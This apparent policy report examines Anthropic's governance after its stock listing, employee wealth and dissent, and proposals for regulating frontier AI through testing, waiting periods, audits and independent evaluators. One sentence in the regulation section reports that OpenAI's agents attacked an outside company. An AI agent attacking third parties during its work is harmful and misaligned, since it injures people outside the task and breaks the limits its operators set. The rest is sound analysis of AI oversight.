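At a valuation of $1.3 trillion, Anthropic was priced at about 37 times its revenue of the previous twelve months. Investors would hardly pay that much unless they expected sales to keep growing fast, so news of slower growth could cut the share price sharply. That would also reduce the wealth of Anthropic's employees. NPR reported that the company's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, an average of about $44 million each, although early employees must own far more than recent ones. A 10% fall in the price would reduce the average holding by more than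 $4 million on paper. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day, so most of their wealth still depends on the price.

WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that each of the seven founders has a stake worth more than $20 billion, and that together they sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, worth about $1.9 billion. The founders have said they will give 80% of their equity to charity. This voluntary commitment weakens their personal interest in a high share price but doesn't remove it, since a higher price would let them give more. Wealth can also make people more independent, because an employee with millions of dollars can afford to resign over a safety decision.

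### Who can overrule whom

Public shareholders have little direct power over Anthropic. Their shares carry one vote each, but the founders' company, Founder LLC, holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many other shares exist. According to Financial Express, each founder still at Anthropic has one vote on how to use that share, so Amodei alone does not control the company. Amazon's and Google's shares generally carry no votes, but both companies can still put pressure on Anthropic as its suppliers and resellers.

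| Decision | Who has the power |
|---|---|
| Electing and removing four of the seven directors | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Electing the other three directors | Founders, through their 50.1% |
| Ordinary shareholder proposals | Founders, through their 50.1% |
| Dismissing the chief executive | The board, not the Trust directly |
| Dissolving the Trust | All seven founders together with a majority of voting shareholders |

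The Trust can therefore replace most of the board if it thinks the company has become reckless, and the directors it elects could dismiss Amodei. But the provision in the last row of the table gives the founders a way to remove the Trust. Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that if the company were divided over whether to delay a very advanced model for further tests, founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee" and neutralise the trustees' control. Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion from the prospectus.

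OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days after pressure from Microsoft and from employees who owned valuable equity, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Anthropic's general counsel at the time, Brian Israel, assured worried clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. The Trust does have a firmer legal position, since dissolving it requires every founder's agreement. But the episode suggests that staff with valuable shares can defeat a board without changing any rules, by threatening to leave.

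Employees do have some formal votes on certain matters, through a special class of shares. Mowshowitz explains that these votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity. This reduces Tallarita's worry a little, because the staff with the most votes are those who have promised to give the most away, though their chosen charities would still benefit from a high share price.

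Mowshowitz doubts that the Trust would intervene on safety in any case. He thinks it looks well suited to corporate governance but not designed for AI safety. Anthropic intends the Trust to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and its current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

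The same arrangement that lets the founders overrule others also shields them from the stock market. An investor who dislikes a model delay can sell the shares but cannot vote out the founders' directors, and a hostile buyer cannot take control by buying shares. When trading opened, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he said. The founders' voting power makes this pledge more believable than it would be from the head of an ordinary listed company, who can be fired for missing a profit target.

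Founder control offers only limited protection, however. Tallarita argues that if safety decisions hurt profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to exert pressure. That pressure need not come through votes. A lower share price makes it more expensive to pay staff in shares and to raise the money that the computing contracts may require, and lenders have contractual claims that founders cannot vote down. Founder control guards against impatient shareholders, but it also protects a decision by the founders to go faster, and they believe that Anthropic has to stay at the frontier.

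The protection will change once most founders have left and their special share is gone. The Trust will still elect most of the board, and directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for shareholders to replace them quickly.

### Dissent among current and former staff

Some of the strongest doubts come from people who have worked at Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that both Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". On the day of the listing he spoke outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Its early staff came mostly from the AI safety community, and it now employs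 more than 5,000 people.

These accounts come from a small group, and people who resign in protest are by definition unhappier than those who stay. But employees who stay have a financial reason to keep quiet, so their silence is weak evidence that they agree with the company. Some do speak up. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, estimated a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade, Wang and Soni reported. He evidently thinks he can do more about the danger from inside the company, which is also Amodei's argument for founding it.

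Dissent may have had some effect. The Los Angeles Times described Amodei's September essay, in which he called for slower progress, as a response to Coxon's resignation. If so, one researcher's departure shifted the company's public position within days, but the product schedule hardly changed, and Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the essay. Staff opinion could matter again if the founders and the Trust were in a dispute, because the founders would find it much harder to override the trustees if employees supported them. Employees become less likely to side with the Trust as those who joined for safety leave or become a smaller minority.

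## What the argument implies for regulation

A long pause would harm Anthropic less if its rivals had to pause too, and only governments can make every developer pause. The company's success has therefore become evidence in the debate about AI law, and it can support three different conclusions.

### Three conclusions from the same success

Amodei concludes that AI companies can afford rules modelled on Anthropic's practices. In November he presented the steps Anthropic had already taken as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles". If a company can assess its models' risks, admit outside evaluators and postpone training while earning $17 billion a quarter, a law requiring the same of its rivals should not ruin them. But this reasoning applies only to the practices Anthropic has adopted, and the company's fast growth made those easier to afford than they would be for most companies.

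One could also conclude that rules are unnecessary. If safer technology makes more money, as Clark said in 2024, companies will provide it without a law. Few opponents of regulation rely on this argument. President Trump has argued instead that China could catch up and that strict rules would slow American progress. But the White House accord depends on a similar assumption. It is voluntary and carries no legal penalties, so its signatories will keep to it only while it benefits them. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* raised the possibility that the market would reward Anthropic's approach with a premium valuation, in an industry where companies believe slow developers get beaten.

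People who hold the third view think the market rewards only the safety that buyers want, so the law must require restraint. Mowshowitz supports keeping developers liable for the harm they cause, but thinks liability is not enough on its own because "the incentives do not line up". Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that regulation shapes what companies find profitable. He calls the present contest for market share and investors' money "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

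Amodei holds this view as well as the first. In September he wrote that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. The two views are compatible, because a safeguard that would make one developer fall behind the frontier if it acted alone may not do so if all developers adopt it. The evidence on sales favours the third view over the second. Customers pay for reliable models, but OpenAI's revenue growth sped up after its agents attacked an outside company.

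### From coordination to legislation

Amodei did not always want binding rules on models. He later explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have created paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore backed laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures. Anthropic (2025) endorsed one such bill, California's SB 53, saying it would have preferred federal rules to "a patchwork of state regulations" but that AI would advance before Washington acted.

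Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview meant disclosure was no longer enough. He proposed treating AI models like aircraft, with qualified outsiders testing the largest models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government able to block a model that failed.

In his September essay, Amodei called for slower progress, with limits on pace that depended on agreement among developers. He noted that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back a product. In November he turned the plan into five principles for legislation.

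| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic has done |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Reports before training or internal use, as well as before release | Begun assessing internal training and use |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with power to block a model | Tested models before release |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access for outside assessors | Admitted a METR team |
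| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build its successors | Planned a 14-day trial |
| Pacing | No further training or use past set thresholds until safeguards catch up | Postponed its next model by at least six weeks |

Anthropic comes close to meeting the first three principles but is far from complying with the speed limit. Its record therefore provides little evidence about whether a developer could follow the most restrictive part of the plan and stay competitive. Amodei compared the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. The wait would also give people time to test each model before using it to speed up the next round of research.

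Amodei wants a law because a single company that abandons its voluntary promises can endanger the public, and because "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as Mowshowitz quotes him. He also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he says compliance should not protect a developer from lawsuits.

The proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Safety experts told Common Dreams that the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances (*As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first.

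### What legislators have enacted

Amodei's principles go well beyond any American law on frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers then overhauled it, and the act now closely resembles California's.

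Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first US law to make large AI developers hire an independent auditor to check their compliance each year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reported compliance to outside verification. But McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* noted that the bill sent to the governor gave private citizens no right to sue. An outsider harmed by a model would therefore have to rely on other laws.

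| Measure | Status | Main demand | Power to block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Published safety framework, incident reports | No |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Similar to California's | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from January 2028 | The same, plus a yearly outside audit | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Independent auditors or evaluators | No |
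| US Senate draft | Under negotiation in September 2026 | Duty of care | Yes |
| Amodei's principles | Proposal | Testing, waiting period, capability thresholds | Yes |

The measures that don't let regulators block a release mostly require developers to document what they do, which Anthropic was doing before any law required it. Developers can afford to comply, but they still decide whether to release a model.

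Two California bills from 2025 concern the people who check AI systems. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI systems, and certification would have given developers a defence in some lawsuits. Amodei opposes giving developers legal protection in return for certification. AB 1405 was written to make AI auditors enrol with the state and to let people report an auditor's misconduct. This addresses a weakness of any audit law, since an audit is of little use if the auditor is careless or wants to please the client.

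The Senate draft in the table would also preempt, or override, state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft that would do so for three years. One safety group said the House draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defends preemption on the grounds that a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing.

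### What compliance costs, and who bears it

There are few published estimates of what the frontier laws cost developers, and the closest figures are for European rules. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system for high-risk AI products, and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. These costs hardly depend on sales, so at the upper estimate the set-up would cost 3.3% of annual revenue for a company that earns €10 million, but less than 0.1% for one that earns €500 million.

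Fixed costs can therefore help large firms. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied websites after the European Union began enforcing its privacy law, the GDPR, in 2018. In the first week, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and the supplier market became 17% more concentrated because sites were more likely to drop small suppliers. The GDPR applied to companies of almost every size.

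The American frontier laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but their strictest duties apply only to developers that earned over $500 million in the previous calendar year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that affiliates' revenue counts towards this total, so a large company cannot avoid the duties by moving its AI work to a small subsidiary. If these duties cost a hypothetical $10 million a year, they would take at most 2% of the revenue of any developer they cover. At its third-quarter revenue pace, Anthropic would spend about 0.015% of its revenue on them.

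The thresholds address much, but not all, of the objection that these laws would crush start-ups. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, reports that start-ups dispute whether the exemptions spare them. Developers below $500 million still have some duties if they train a frontier model. The laws could also lead to higher prices or slower releases for start-ups that build on other companies' models. The number of models above the computing threshold will grow from a handful today to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to projections in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

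A revenue threshold also exempts some companies that may be dangerous. Anthropic earned less than $500 million in 2024, so the threshold would probably have exempted it from the strictest duties in 2025. That year it released Claude Opus 4, which needed extra safeguards against biological weapons. A developer funded by investors could train an equally capable model today with little revenue. A threshold based on computing power or tested abilities would cover such a developer, but it would also impose the fixed costs on smaller firms.

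Some small businesses do face a patchwork of state rules, but mostly from laws that don't target frontier AI developers. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, told the panel Keith covered that inconsistent state rules could burden smaller companies most. His example was laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the data they could use to do it. This is a reason to harmonise rules for ordinary AI products, where Mowshowitz also sees room for preemption, but it hardly applies to laws aimed at a few frontier developers.

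### Whether Anthropic would gain from its own rules

Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. A company can even profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but says Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he would revise them if they got in its way. Under those proposals, Karpf says, the government would force rivals to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) makes a harsher charge from the political right, claiming that the institutions meant to oversee developers depend on Anthropic's founders, investors and friends.

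The size thresholds do not fully answer this charge, because Anthropic's main competitors are not start-ups. Rules on risk reports and embedded evaluators would add some costs for OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI but very little for Anthropic. The benefit to Anthropic would still be modest, since six evaluators and a yearly audit are trivial expenses for companies of that size, though rivals may mind the loss of secrecy more than the expense.

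Amodei's most self-interested proposals may be the ones about China. He wants the United States to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad and act against distillation, in which a developer trains a cheap model on a better model's answers. These measures would slow the Chinese developers whose low prices threaten Anthropic's margins. They could also make pacing safer by protecting the lead that would give American developers time to be cautious, so the commercial and public reasons for them are hard to tell apart.

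Other parts of the plan don't fit the charge well. Companies seeking protection through regulation usually want a single federal rule that overrides stricter state laws and a shield from lawsuits if they comply. Amodei opposes both. The waiting period would also apply to Anthropic, and would last at least four times as long as the company's own trial. If AI keeps speeding up AI research, the leading company has the most to gain from using each new model immediately, so a waiting period would limit its ability to extend its lead. The pacing principle could also let slower rivals catch up while the leader improves its safeguards.

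Anthropic has a commercial reason to want rules that bind everyone, even if they give it no advantage over its rivals. It told investors that a serious incident involving any developer's AI could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt its business, according to Boston 25 News. Rules that make a rival's accident less likely would protect both Anthropic's sales and the public. However, Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the listing.

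### Whether rules can make firms more competitive

Supporters of regulation sometimes argue that it pays for itself. In 1991 the business scholar Michael Porter proposed that strict but well-designed environmental rules push firms to find better methods, and that the resulting savings or improvements could offset some or all of the cost of compliance. Firms that adapted early would also have an advantage once other countries adopted similar rules. Porter developed this idea with Claas van der Linde in 1995, and economists call it the Porter hypothesis. If it held for AI, Anthropic's success would be an early example of how regulation could benefit other developers.

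Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied in 1995 that firms would not need a law to make them do something profitable. Porter answered that managers have limited attention and overlook opportunities until a rule makes them look. Both can be right in different industries, so the question is empirical.

Economists have since split the hypothesis into a weak version, that regulation causes some innovation, and a strong one, that it makes firms more competitive overall. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found in 1997 that American manufacturing industries with rising compliance spending later spent more on research but did not obtain noticeably more patents. In 2011 Paul Lanoie and colleagues reported that regulation was clearly linked to environmental innovation at about 4,200 facilities in seven wealthy countries, which supports the weak version, but they found no support for the strong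 one. Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb combined 103 studies in 2018. The most common result was no statistically significant effect on competitiveness, and positive effects were more likely for whole countries or regions than for individual firms.

Anthropic's classifiers fit the weak version by analogy. After the company committed to screening for misuse, its engineers cut the extra computing to a small fraction of what the first classifiers needed. Engineers at other developers would probably find similar savings if a law required such screening. But cheaper screening does not attract customers who have no interest in it, so this example supports only the conclusion that many safeguards become cheaper with practice.

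The research is less reassuring about limits on the pace of AI development. A factory can often cut its pollution while selling the same product, but a waiting period delays the improvements AI developers compete on. Developers could find faster ways to do safety testing during the wait, but they would still have to wait as long as the law required. The studies therefore suggest that disclosure, audits and screening would do little harm to competitiveness, while limits on speed would have to be justified by the harm they would prevent.

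### Who should do the checking

Karpf objects mainly to letting the industry set its own pace. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf pointed out that bank supervisors work only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He argued that voluntary evaluators would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth of an Anthropic salary, they would soon apply for jobs there, and if Anthropic's backers paid them well, they would not be independent.

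Karpf wrote this in September, before Amodei published his proposals for legislation. The proposals address part of Karpf's argument by requiring evaluators, but they do not settle who chooses and pays them. Illinois lets developers hire their own auditors, the arrangement Karpf fears.

An experiment in India shows how much auditors' independence matters. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Legislators could copy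 this method for AI by charging developers a fee and letting a public body assign the auditors, though the gain could be smaller because the risk from an AI model is harder to measure than pollution.

Disclosure laws also need someone to judge what developers disclose. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that a company may submit one version to comply with the law and use another in practice. A company has an ordinary legal reason to keep the two separate. California can fine a large developer for breaking the framework it publishes under the law, so each promise in that framework adds legal risk. But the risk is small, because the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

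Karpf also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who has said that the agency could do much more with its existing powers to hold developers responsible for harm. But enforcement after the event would come too late to prevent a catastrophe, which is what Amodei's testing and blocking powers are meant to do.

### The risk of political retaliation

Anthropic told investors that its support for regulation could hurt the business. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company's prospectus listed possible investigations, selective application of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. The prospectus does not name Trump, who had mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel" in a September post. The company said it expected to continue its political advocacy anyway.

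The warning is more credible than most risk factors because the Pentagon had already blacklisted the company. It is also some evidence against the theory that Anthropic is seeking regulatory capture, since a company that had captured its regulators would not expect them to single it out. It may discourage imitation, because rivals who see that speaking up for safety rules brings investigations have a reason to stay quiet, whatever customers and recruits think.

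Retaliation is easier when officials act case by case. In June, during the suspension of Fable 5, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune that he expected Anthropic and the government to make up soon, and then "in six weeks it'll happen again". He thought this way of regulating was inefficient and would have a "chilling effect" on research. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to prefer a statute with published tests and a fixed procedure. But a statute that lets officials block unsafe models could also give a hostile administration another way to retaliate. Amodei's June proposal would limit the power to four named risks and add protections against political favouritism, but developers who distrust the government will want to know how well those protections would work.
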